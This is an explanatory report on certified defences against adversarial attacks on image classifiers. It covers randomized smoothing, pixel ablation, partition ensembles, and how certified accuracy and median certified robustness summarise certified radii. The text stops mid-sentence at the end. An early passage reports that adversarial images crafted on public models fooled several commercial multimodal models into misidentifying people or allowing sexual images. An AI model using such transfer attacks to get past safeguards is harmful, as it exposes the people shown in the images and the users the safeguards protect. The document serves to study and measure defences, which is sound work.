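# Median certified robustness and certified accuracy as measures of certified defences

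## What a certified defence proves about a single input

A certified defence is a classifier with a procedure that proves, for a given input, that no attack up to some size can change the classifier's answer. The size covered by the proof varies between inputs. For example, the proof may cover changes to several pixels for a clearly written digit, but to none for a smudged one. Certified accuracy and median certified robustness each summarise these sizes in a single number, which researchers use to compare defences.

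### Attacks and broken defences

Most of this work concerns images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to an ordinary input, by some measure of distance, but that the classifier labels wrongly. To a person the two images look alike. Models are still vulnerable after more than a decade of research. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images with a standard method, using only publicly available image models to work out the changes. The altered images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, whose weights the attackers had never seen. Across hundreds of attempts to make six commercial models misidentify people or allow sexual images, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the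 model and the task.

An attacker can also tamper with the classifier's training data, which is called a poisoning attack. A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input.

No classifier can resist unlimited tampering, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which defines what the attacker may change and how to measure the size of the change. Three measures are common for test images. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, and the L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. For training data, the measure is usually the number of examples inserted, removed or relabelled.

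Before certificates, the only evidence for a defence was that known attacks failed against it, and this evidence turned out to be poor. Most strong attacks take many small steps along the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error. If a defence contains a rounding step or a random transformation, the gradient may be missing or useless, and the attack stalls even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on this effect. By computing gradients with smooth approximations of the awkward steps and averaging over the randomness, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the threat model stated in each defence's paper. Four of the defences, when used alone, fell to 0% accuracy.

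Testing a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence, does not prove it robust. Many authors were running such tests by 2020, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so no fixed set of tests can establish that a new defence is robust. Because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to rule out every possible attack, which a finite set of experiments cannot do.

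### The certificate and the certified radius

A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer on a particular input stays the same under every change that the threat model allows, up to some size. The certified radius is the largest size that the proof covers. The proof holds however clever the attacker is and however much the attacker knows about the classifier, because it covers every allowed change up to that size, not just those that a search would find. It applies only to changes within the threat model, so a certificate against changes to five pixels does not cover a faint change to all of them.

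A certificate also proves only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a 7 as a 1, the proof that the label will stay 1 may still be sound.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides certification methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether any perturbation within a given distance changes the network's answer. At the time, nobody had made exact methods work on networks larger than a moderate size of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). A conservative method either certifies the input or declines to, and may decline even when the input is safe. The methods below are all conservative.

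The certified radius is a lower bound on the true robustness of the answer, which is the smallest change that would overturn it. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If someone changes the answer by altering 31 pixels, the true robustness is at most 31 pixels. The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent gap between the robustness that smoothing methods can prove and the robustness that attacks reveal. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the classifier is fragile, or only that the proof is weak.

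### Radii from Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the input image, adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies only to this smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may remain as fragile as before.

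Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise and p_A for the probability of the most common label under noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change under any perturbation whose L2 length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 1.28, and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

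If an image has pixel values between 0 and 1, and the base classifier returns "cat" on 90% of copies with noise of σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, or a hundred pixels by 16 each, and the smoothed classifier would still return "cat". If the base classifier returned "cat" on 99% of the copies, the radius would rise to 1.16. More noise also enlarges the radius, unless it makes the image so hard to recognise that the base classifier returns "cat" much less often.

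The proof works by imagining the worst base classifier consistent with p_A. When an attacker shifts the image by some perturbation δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The only known fact about the base classifier is that it assigns "cat" to 90% of the original cloud. Which classifier of that description would lose the most "cat" votes after the shift? It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the side of the original image and some other label beyond. In the example the boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image towards it by ‖δ‖, the length of δ, uses up ‖δ‖/σ of those standard deviations, and the share of "cat" votes becomes

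Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A shift of 0.4 leaves "cat" with about 68% of the votes. At 0.64 the share falls to exactly one half, and the guarantee stops there. The argument does not depend on the inner workings of the base classifier, so the method suits networks far too large for exact verification.

This version treats all labels other than "cat" as a single label. If the probability p_B of the runner-up label is also available, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is at least as large. Researchers cannot compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they estimate conservative bounds from a finite sample of noisy copies of the input. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

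Cohen and colleagues also showed that their bound is tight. Given only the label probabilities, nobody can certify a larger L2 radius, because the worst-case classifier with the flat boundary would change its answer just outside it. An actual neural network is seldom that classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports an attack on a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For images that were correctly classified with a certified radius R, the researchers searched for adversarial examples beyond R. They found them within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. The true robustness was therefore less than twice the certified radius for about half of the images. The other half either were much more robust than the proof could establish or would have been misclassified under a better attack, and the experiment cannot separate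 these cases.

### Radii from hidden pixels

Gaussian noise suits attacks that change many pixels slightly. To defend against an attacker who may change a few pixels in any way, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead of adding noise to them. From an image of d pixels, their method keeps a random k and replaces the rest with a "no information" value, distinct from black, white or any grey. A base classifier trained on such fragments labels the result. The method repeats this for many random choices of k pixels and returns the most common label.

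Suppose the attacker changes ρ pixels. A fragment that contains none of them is identical to the fragment that the clean image would have given, and so is its label. Only fragments with at least one altered pixel can change their vote. Of the C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d, exactly C(d−ρ, k) avoid all the altered ones, so the share of fragments that the attacker can touch is

Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k).

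An attack on ρ pixels can raise or lower the probability of any label by at most Δ. If the top label has probability p and p − Δ is above one half, no such attack can displace it. The certified radius is the largest ρ for which this holds.

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels, and Levine and Feizi got good results there with k = 45. The formula then gives these values:

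| Pixels changed (ρ) | Share of fragments affected (Δ) | Vote share the top label needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | above 55.7% |
| 4 | 0.211 | above 71.1% |
| 8 | 0.378 | above 87.8% |
| 9 | 0.414 | above 91.4% |
| 11 | 0.480 | above 98.0% |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible |

An image whose correct label wins 90% of the fragments has a certified radius of 8 pixels, the largest number for which that share of the vote is enough. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify 12 pixels, because an attacker who can change that many can affect more than half of the fragments.

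The proof is again pessimistic, because it assumes that every fragment with an altered pixel is misclassified, when a single altered pixel among 45 will often make no difference. With this setting, Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST test images against changes to 8 pixels. When they attacked 275 of the images with an existing method, the median attack needed 31 pixels to make the classifier give a wrong answer or decline to answer. The true number of pixels needed for a typical digit therefore lies between 8 and 31.

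### Radii from a divided training set

The same counting works when the attacker tampers with the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets the k classifiers vote on a test input. It assigns each training example to a part using a rule that depends only on that example (for images, the sum of the pixel values). Inserting or removing one example therefore doesn't move any others, so it affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

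At worst, inserting or removing one training image switches one member's vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The certified radius is therefore half the vote gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Suppose 1,200 members vote, with 900 for "7", 100 for the runner-up "1", and the rest scattered among other labels. The gap is 800, so the radius is 400 insertions or removals, or 399 if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. Replacing a training image with a doctored version counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion. The members train by a fixed procedure with fixed random seeds, so the certificate involves no sampling and holds with certainty.

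Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the data by feature instead of by example. If the training set is a table with one row per example and one column per feature (a pixel, say, or a sensor reading), each member of the ensemble gets a separate set of columns and uses only those features, both in training and at test time. An attacker who controls one sensor can therefore corrupt its reading in every training example and in the test input, but affects only one member. The radius is again half the vote gap, now counted in features, and it covers poisoning, backdoor attacks and attacks on the test input together. A feature that the attacker alters in both the training data and the test input counts only once.

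### From many radii to a few numbers

For each input, a certified defence gives a label and a radius, which might be an L2 distance of 0.64, 8 pixels or 400 training examples. Certifying the whole MNIST test set produces 10,000 radii, some large, many middling and some zero. The classifier also mislabels some inputs, and a valid proof that a wrong label won't change within the radius doesn't help the user. Readers can't compare two such lists by eye, and one defence may have more inputs with a modest radius while the other has fewer with a very large one. Anyone summarising the results has to decide which attack sizes count and how to treat the wrong answers.

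## Certified accuracy at a chosen attack size

One way to summarise a list of radii is to fix an attack size, r, and count the test inputs on which the classifier is both correct and provably safe up to that size. Certified accuracy at r is this count as a share of the whole test set:

CA(r) = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and Rᵢ ≥ r].

Here n is the number of test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's label for input i, yᵢ is the true label, and Rᵢ is the certified radius. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The formula works for any threat model. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses it for poisoned training data, where r is the number of training examples an attacker may alter.

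Suppose a defence against altered pixels classifies ten images of digits. It gets eight right, with certified radii of 0, 2, 4, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 11 pixels, and two wrong, with certified radii of 3 and 10.

| Attack size r (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |

The misread digit with a radius of 10 never counts, because its label is wrong.

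Plotting these values against r gives the certified accuracy curve. The curve never rises as r increases, because every input with a radius of at least 8 also has a radius of at least 5. The drop between two thresholds is the share of inputs whose radius is at least the first threshold but below the second. The median certified robustness is the largest attack size at which the curve is at least 50%, which is 5 pixels here.

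### A floor on accuracy under attack

If an attacker may change up to 8 pixels in each of the ten digits, four digits will keep their correct labels whatever the attacker does, so accuracy under attack is at least 40%. It may well be higher, since each radius is only a lower bound. Levine and Feizi describe certified accuracy as the accuracy guaranteed when an attacker corrupts every image by up to the chosen amount. Their certificates are based on random samples and each holds with 95% confidence, so their lower bound on accuracy is also statistical, not certain.

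The lower bound assumes that an attacker can tailor a separate attack to each input. This is appropriate for attacks on test images but too pessimistic for poisoning, where the attacker must use the same corrupted training set against all test inputs. Lai and colleagues measured the difference on a classifier that adapts CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to new classes using ten labelled examples per class. The classifier compares a test image with these examples and with the name of each class, and discards the most extreme distances so that a few poisoned examples have little influence.

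With four poisoned examples, the ordinary certified accuracy on a set of photographs was 71%. When Lai and colleagues bounded the damage that one shared set of four poisoned examples could do across all the test images, the guaranteed accuracy of the same classifier rose to 85%. On Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, it rose from 24% to 41%, again with no change to the classifier.

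The size of the test set also limits the precision of certified accuracy. The guarantee covers the inputs that the researchers certified, and for new inputs the figure is only an estimate. Levine and Feizi used 400 images for ImageNet, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for a score near 50%. Lai and colleagues' main comparison used only 50 test inputs per dataset, so each input accounted for two percentage points.

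The floor is useful only if r matches something an attacker might do. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) derives r from the attack, for language models that sort network traffic into attack categories. In one dataset, an intruder directly controls 14 features of the traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers. If the intruder can shift each by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale, the L2 length of the whole change is at most 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. Certified accuracy at 0.19 is therefore a floor on accuracy against this intruder. Across this dataset and a second one, with its own threshold, Li's method certified between 55% and 100% of the inputs. In most image research no such calculation is available, and researchers choose r by convention or report results for several values.

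### Quantities with similar names

Clean accuracy is the fraction of unattacked inputs that are labelled correctly, with no proof required. It equals certified accuracy at r = 0 for an ensemble that counts its members' votes, since an attack of size zero changes nothing. The two can differ in methods that estimate the votes from random samples, because these methods sometimes abstain.

Levine and Feizi use one sampling procedure to choose a label and another to certify it. The first abstains if the leading labels are too close to separate. The second requires confidence that the leading label has more than half of the votes. If "cat" gets 45% of the votes and "dog" 30%, the classifier can return "cat" but can't certify it, even at radius 0. A cat image with these votes counts towards clean accuracy but not towards certified accuracy at radius 0. If the first procedure abstains, the image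 counts towards neither.

Not everyone applies this rule. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested Levine and Feizi's method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each with 1,024 pixels. With 10 pixels kept in each fragment, they report certified accuracy at 0 as 62.73%, the same as clean accuracy. They also report a median certified robustness of 0, so certified accuracy at one pixel must be below 50%. Yet one altered pixel appears in only about 1% of the fragments, so the share of votes needed rises only from 50% to 51%. Certified accuracy falls by more than 12 points over this small step, which suggests that the figure at 0 includes correct answers with less than half of the votes, which the method cannot certify.

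Abstention can also be the main reason for a low score. Li compared two ways of adding noise to network traffic: to every feature, or only to those that an intruder controls. With noise in every feature, the classifier abstained on up to 68% of inputs, compared with 8% on the same dataset when the noise was restricted. The gap in certified accuracy reached 72 points, but much of it arose because both versions had been trained with noise only in the controllable features. When Li trained the version with noise in every feature on that same kind of noise, the gap shrank to between 4 and 19 points. The abstention rate has to be reported alongside certified accuracy, which doesn't show whether the other inputs were misclassified, had radii that were too small or received no answer.

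The certified ratio is the share of inputs with a certificate, whether or not the label is right. For the ten digits at r = 8 it is 50%, because the misread digit with a radius of 10 now counts. Conditional accuracy is the share of certified inputs that have the right label, which is four out of five, or 80%. The three quantities are linked:

certified accuracy = certified ratio × conditional accuracy.

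Someone using the classifier doesn't know the true label and sees only whether a prediction has a certificate. Conditional accuracy estimates how much to trust a prediction that has one. But it is a poor basis for ranking defences, because a method that certifies only one easy input in a hundred can score 100%. It also doesn't have to fall as r grows. In the example, it drops from 80% at r = 8 to 50% at r = 10, then returns to 100% at r = 11, where only one digit is still certified and its prediction is correct.

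### Warnings, attacked inputs and error bands

In a patch attack, the attacker replaces one block of an image, much as a sticker covers part of a road sign. Some defences aim only to detect the patch, so they may return a wrong label as long as they also give a warning. For these defences, "certified" means that every patched version of the image that gets a wrong label will trigger a warning.

The usual method slides a mask across the image and classifies the masked copy at each position. For any possible patch, at least one position hides it completely. If all the copies of a clean image get the true label, the method certifies the image. An attacker may still add a patch that changes the label of the full image, but the copy whose mask hides the patch will get the true label, and this disagreement triggers the warning.

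*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the method in a system named HiCert. HiCert also certifies images with some wrongly labelled masked copies, if the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold, τ. To keep the guarantee valid, HiCert has to warn about more inputs. It warns whenever a masked copy gets a different label from the full image or the classifier's confidence in the copy's label is below τ. The results below are for ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image and a clean accuracy of 82.5%.

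| | Usual method | HiCert, τ = 0.5 | HiCert, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 69.3% | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Certified accuracy, counting only images without a warning | 69.3% | 61.4% | 13.7% |
| Certified ratio | 69.3% | 81.6% | 97.5% |
| Correctly labelled clean images that trigger a warning | 16.0% | 25.6% | 83.4% |

HiCert with τ = 0.9 has the best result of the three in the first row, protecting almost every image that the classifier gets right, but the worst in the second, because it also warns about most clean images. With τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image and warn about every input, so its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy, but no image would pass without a warning. How much this matters depends on how disruptive false alarms are. A checkpoint that can inspect every flagged item by hand may accept many of them, but a car can't stop for most road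 signs.

According to Zhou and colleagues, some research groups require a defence to issue no warning on the clean images that it certifies, some require this for only a subset of those images, and some do not require it at all. Groups also disagree about which attacks a defence has to detect. Some try to detect every patched image with a wrong label, and others only patches that change the label. If a classifier mislabels a clean sign but issues a warning, an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and removes the warning, and the narrower aim would not cover this attack.

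The certified ratio is more informative for detection than for other defences. When HiCert certifies an image that the classifier mislabels, it guarantees a warning for that image and for all its mislabelled patched versions. Such images account for the 15-point gap between HiCert's certified accuracy and its certified ratio at τ = 0.9. Readers still need to check which quantity a table contains. Zhou and colleagues point out that the main tables in the published paper on PatchCensor, an earlier detector, used the same names for different quantities, an error its authors later corrected.

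Other patch defences have to recover the correct label, and the choice of test images can reverse their ranking. Certified accuracy is normally measured on clean images, but a deployed classifier may receive an image that already contains a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore also measure adversarial certified accuracy in *MRCert*. They take patched images that fool the underlying classifier and calculate the share that the defence both labels correctly and certifies.

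On clean ImageNet images, with patches 16 pixels wide, an existing defence named PatchCURE had a certified accuracy of 63.5%, against 57.8% for the proposed method, MRCert. On images from an actual attack, MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy was 35.1% and PatchCURE's was zero. PatchCURE can often recover the right label for an attacked image, but it issues a certificate only if the labels predicted for all the masked copies match the label predicted for the full image. If a patch has changed the full image's label, the label for the copy that hides the patch no longer matches it. Certified accuracy on clean images is still a valid lower bound on how often PatchCURE returns the right label, but it doesn't measure how often a user who receives an attacked image will also receive a certificate.

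When a model predicts a number, such as a temperature, "correct" also has to be defined. Hammoudeh and Lowd count a prediction as correct if it falls within a band around the true value, which is 3°C either side for temperatures and 15% either side for house prices. Each member of their ensemble predicts a number, and the ensemble returns the median. To push the median above the band, an attacker has to move enough predictions past the upper edge, so the certificate again comes from counting votes, here for "above" or "below" the edge. The lower edge is treated the same way, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two results. With 21 members, the ensemble's certified accuracy on the weather data was 76.1% with no attack and 50.0% when an attacker could alter four of the 128 features. A wider band would raise certified accuracy or leave it unchanged at every attack size, so results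 with different bands are not comparable.

### When curves cross

A comparison at one attack size may not hold at another. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensembles for CIFAR-10, in which each member uses a separate set of pixels, are an example. The table gives certified accuracy for five of the ten ensemble sizes they tested.

| Members | 0 pixels | 13 pixels | 26 pixels | 39 pixels | 91 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
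| 5 | 91.46% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | 62.39% | 47.74% | 33.48% | 19.67% | 0% |
| 250 | 53.30% | 43.98% | 35.63% | 28.37% | 7.04% |
| 500 | 43.79% | 38.75% | 33.63% | 28.86% | 14.32% |
| 1,024 | 33.01% | 29.70% | 26.95% | 24.14% | 15.41% |
| Best at each size | 91.46% | 47.74% | 35.63% | 28.86% | 15.41% |

At an attack size of 13 pixels, the ensemble with 115 members has a certified accuracy 18 points higher than the one with 1,024, but at 39 pixels it is more than 4 points lower. If a report gives only one of these sizes, the ensemble it recommends will depend on which size it uses.

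The curves cross because the number of members affects both accuracy and the largest possible radius. The radius is half the vote gap, so 115 members cannot certify more than 57 pixels, even when all their votes are for the same class. Each of those members receives about nine pixels of the image. With 1,024 members the limit rises to about 512 pixels, but each member receives only one pixel, and the ensemble labels only a third of the clean images correctly.

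The same limit can make a curve drop suddenly. In a separate comparison, an ensemble of 25 members certified 53.0% of the images at 8 pixels and 25.0% at 12. At 13 pixels it certified none, because 25 votes cannot certify a radius above 12. A table that starts at 13 pixels would show only zeros for this ensemble and omit its results at smaller sizes.

In Lai and colleagues' results on poisoned examples, the better method also depends on the attack size. On their set of photographs, the basic method certified 92% of test images against three poisoned examples and none against five. A variant that adds noise to the examples and then removes it with an image-generating model certified 74% against three and 62% against five. With ten examples per class, the recommended setting of the basic method discards four distances at each end, so it cannot withstand five poisoned examples in one class.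 The comparison is not quite fair because the variant's certificate covers only faint changes to the poisoned images, while the basic method's covers any change.

When curves cross, researchers sometimes plot an envelope, which takes the best setting at each attack size. The last row of the table gives five points on such an envelope. Hammoudeh and Lowd plotted envelopes over ten settings for their own method and for Levine and Feizi's pixel-hiding defence. They used a stronger voting rule than the one in the table, adding a second round in which all the members choose between the two leading labels. With this rule, their own method's CIFAR-10 envelope was higher at every attack size, by up to 14 points. Such an envelope is a reasonable way to compare two families of defences if the defender knows the attack size in advance and can tune the defence to it.

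No single model matches the envelope at every attack size. The 91.46% at zero pixels comes from an ensemble of five members, and the 28.86% at 39 pixels comes from one of 500. The five-member ensemble has no guarantee at 13 pixels, and the 500-member ensemble classifies fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Running all the ensembles and using whichever gives the largest radius for each input wouldn't fix this, because an attack could change which ensemble the system uses, and the separate proofs don't cover that choice. A reader judging a model for deployment needs the curve for that model's setting.

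### Differences between classes

Certified accuracy is an average over the whole test set, and the certified accuracy for a single class can be far lower. In a test set with ten classes of equal size, an overall certified accuracy of 40% could mean 40% in every class, or 100% in four classes and 0% in the other six.

Gaussian smoothing widens the differences in accuracy between classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) measured accuracy for each class of CIFAR-10, using the same noise level σ in training and in smoothing. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67.8% in the worst class and 93.4% in the best. At σ = 1.00, the figures were 20.8% and 72.8%. In one example, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22%, while the classes with high accuracy lost much less.

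These figures measure accuracy without an attack, but they also limit certified accuracy, because only correctly labelled images can count towards it. If the classifier recognises 22% of cats, certified accuracy for cats is at most 22% at every radius. The problem is worst for the settings that do best at large attack sizes, because large radii need a lot of noise. The right-hand end of an envelope for Gaussian smoothing therefore comes from the noisiest models.

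Mohapatra and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the region in which a classifier returns a given label. Noise shrinks this region if regions for other labels surround it. Many noisy copies of an image near the region's edge land outside it, so the smoothed classifier gives the image the label of a neighbouring region. With enough noise, the region disappears and the smoothed classifier never returns that label. In networks trained without noise, smoothing at σ = 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero in more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes, while one class was at 98%.

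Training with noise helps, but it can introduce its own bias, as the same paper proves with a simple example. Class A sits at one point on a line. Most of class B sits a little to the left, and a few members are very far to the right. Without noise, a classifier can separate the two classes perfectly. With heavy noise in training, the individual points blur together, and the classifier separates the classes by their average positions. The few distant members pull the average of class B to the right of class A, so the classifier assigns the left side to class A and mislabels most of class B. With the data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this began at σ of about 0.7, which is within the range that researchers use for images.

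When certified accuracy differs between classes, the overall figure also depends on how common each class is. CIFAR-10 has as many cat images as ship images, but a deployed classifier may receive mostly cat images, and an attacker may target only those.

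## The median certified radius and the treatment of wrong answers

Certified accuracy depends on the attack size that researchers choose, and most image research has no obvious choice. Median certified robustness instead fixes the share of inputs at one half and gives the largest attack that this share can provably withstand, measured in the unit of the threat model.

### The definition and its second form

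Levine and Feizi defined median certified robustness for their pixel-hiding defence. For each test image, they record the largest number of altered pixels for which the defence can prove that the classifier will still return the correct label. If the classifier mislabels the unaltered image, no such number exists, and they record "N/A". The median certified robustness is the median of these values over the whole dataset, with each N/A counted as minus infinity.

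Their example is a dataset of five images with the entries N/A, N/A, 1, 2 and 3. Each N/A marks a wrong answer and counts as minus infinity, so the middle entry is 1 and the median certified robustness is 1 pixel. Dropping the two errors would raise the median to 2. If more than half of the entries are errors, the median is N/A.

Levine and Feizi add that the median is the largest threshold at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019), which appeared slightly earlier, takes this second form as its definition. (Its text calls the quantity "median certified accuracy", although it is a radius.)

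The two forms agree for any odd number of inputs. Certified accuracy at r is at least 50% exactly when at least half of the entries are r or more. With five inputs, at least half means at least three, so if the entries are listed from largest to smallest, with the errors at the end, the third entry must be r or more. The largest such r is the third entry itself, which is the median. The same argument works for any n = 2m + 1, since at least half then means at least m + 1 entries, and entry m + 1 is the median.

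If the number of inputs is even, n = 2m, then half of the list is m entries, so the largest threshold that passes is entry m. The list has two middle entries, m and m + 1, and the two forms agree only if "median" means the larger of these, entry m, known as the upper median.

If four inputs have certified radii of 8, 6, 4 and 2 pixels, certified accuracy is 50% at 6 pixels and 25% at 7, so the threshold form gives a median of 6. The textbook rule averages the two middle entries and gives 5. If the classifier had mislabelled the two inputs with the smallest radii, the threshold form would still give 6, but the textbook rule would average 6 and minus infinity and give minus infinity. On a test set of thousands of images, the two middle entries are usually equal or nearly equal, and the choice of rule matters only when accuracy is almost exactly 50%. This report uses the threshold form, or upper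 median, below.

### Medians of attack sizes

Researchers used the median to summarise attacks before they used it for certificates. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) ran many attacks on each test digit, recorded the size of the smallest change that fooled the classifier, and reported the median over all digits. Digits that the classifier mislabelled without any attack counted as 0, and digits on which every attack failed counted as infinite.

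The paper argues that this median resists outliers, marks the attack size at which accuracy falls to 50%, and doesn't require choosing a threshold. One of its comparisons shows how much a threshold can matter. When attackers could change every pixel value by up to 0.3, a network trained against attacks of that size kept 88% accuracy, while the paper's proposed model, Binary ABS, kept 77%. But Binary ABS had the higher median, at 0.44 compared with 0.34 for the trained network. A threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

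The median is still a single point on the accuracy curve. It fixes a share of inputs instead of an attack size, and 50% is as much a convention as an attack size of 0.3. But the 50% convention is the same for every defence and threat model, so researchers can't pick the size that suits their own method.

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) also used this measure, to score defences in a competition. For each image, the score used the smallest change found by any of the five best attacks. If every attack failed, it used a conservative upper bound instead of infinity.

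A median attack size overstates robustness if the attacks are weak. According to the MNIST paper, earlier tests of the network trained at 0.3 had given a median L2 distance above 5, and another attack reduced this to 1.4. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the median is infinite when an attack fails on more than half of the images. They got this result with a simple gradient attack against a classifier that compares each digit with stored examples. When they used the best of six attacks for each digit, the median for the same classifier was 1.5.

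The certified median is a lower bound on the true median robustness and the attack median is an upper bound, because each image's true robustness lies between its certified radius and the smallest successful attack found. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi reported a certified median of 8 pixels and an attack median of 31. The gap is far wider in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, which measures an attack by how much brightness it moves across the image and how far. Its median attack was about a hundred times larger than its median certificate.

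Better attacks lower the upper bound on robustness, and better proofs raise the lower bound. For a later version of Levine and Feizi's defence with a tighter proof, Hammoudeh and Lowd list a best median of 10 pixels on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, compared with 7 and 8 for the original.

### Why wrong answers rank last

Suppose a car's camera reads a speed limit of 30 as 80, with a proof that no change to ten pixels can alter the reading. The passengers are in the same danger as without the proof, and an attacker who wants the car to speed doesn't need to alter the image. The proof does stop an attacker from turning the 80 into 120, but this is of little benefit. The HiCert warning system of Zhou and colleagues is an exception, because its certificates guarantee a warning when the label is wrong.

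Leaving out wrong answers because their certificates are worthless, and taking the median over the correct ones, rewards a classifier for failing on hard inputs. Suppose a classifier labels five inputs correctly, with radii of 1, 1, 2, 8 and 9, so that its median is 2. After a change in training, it mislabels the two inputs with radius 1. The remaining radii are 2, 8 and 9, so the median quadruples to 8 even though the classifier has become worse.

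Such a change is quite likely in practice, because an input has a small radius when the votes for its label win only narrowly, and a slightly weaker classifier will often get that input wrong. If errors rank last, the median in the example stays at 2. Under this rule, a new error moves one entry to the bottom of the order, which can lower the median but never raise it.

A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, is the extreme case. No attack can change its label, so its certified radius is infinite for every input. If it labels every image a cat and a tenth of the test images are cats, the median radius over correct predictions is infinite. When errors are ranked last, the median is N/A because nine tenths of the predictions are wrong.

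A median radius that leaves out abstentions can be well above zero even when certified accuracy is low, as results on network traffic show. Li takes the median over all inputs on which the classifier does not abstain, whether or not it labels them correctly. For one language model on traffic from internet-connected devices, with noise of σ = 1.00, this median was 0.139. The smoothed classifier labelled only 30% of the inputs correctly, and only 8% were both correctly labelled and had a certified radius of at least 0.05. Over the whole test set, with errors ranked last, the median would be N/A.

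When Li raised the noise from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.00 on this dataset, the median tripled from 0.045 to 0.139, while certified accuracy at 0.05 rose only from 4% to 8%. Li treats certified accuracy as the main measure and uses the median to show how much margin the certificates have. This is reasonable as long as readers don't consider the median alone.

### Minus infinity or zero

In the attack medians, only mislabelled images count as 0, because an attacker has to change a correctly labelled image at least slightly to get a wrong answer. But a correct answer can have a certified radius of 0 if the leading label's share of the votes is too small to prove anything about even the smallest attack. If errors also counted as 0, they would look the same as these correct answers.

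In Levine and Feizi's MNIST results, a classifier that was given only 5 pixels of each digit at a time labelled 32% of the digits correctly, and its median certified robustness was N/A. A classifier that was given 10 pixels labelled 75% correctly, and its median was 0. If errors counted as zero, both medians would be 0, although the second classifier is right more than twice as often.

Counting errors as zero would also mean that certified accuracy at the median radius could fall below 50%. For example, with three errors and two correct predictions with radii of 2 and 3, the median would be 0, but certified accuracy at radius 0 would be only 40%.

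The choice makes no difference to a positive median. For any r above zero, an error falls short of r whether it counts as 0 or as minus infinity, so the same inputs reach r under both rules. If half of them do, the median is at least r either way. The rules can differ only when the median is not positive, where minus infinity separates two results:

- A median of 0 pixels means that at least half of the labels are correct, but the defence can certify fewer than half of the images against a change to one pixel.
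- N/A means that more than half of the entries are errors.

(Averaging the two middle entries would spoil this. If they are an error and 6, the average is 3 under one rule and minus infinity under the other.)

Even so, the line between 0 and N/A depends on how a paper treats correct answers that it cannot certify. In *Wasserstein Smoothing*, an input whose correct label wins a share p of the votes has a certified radius of

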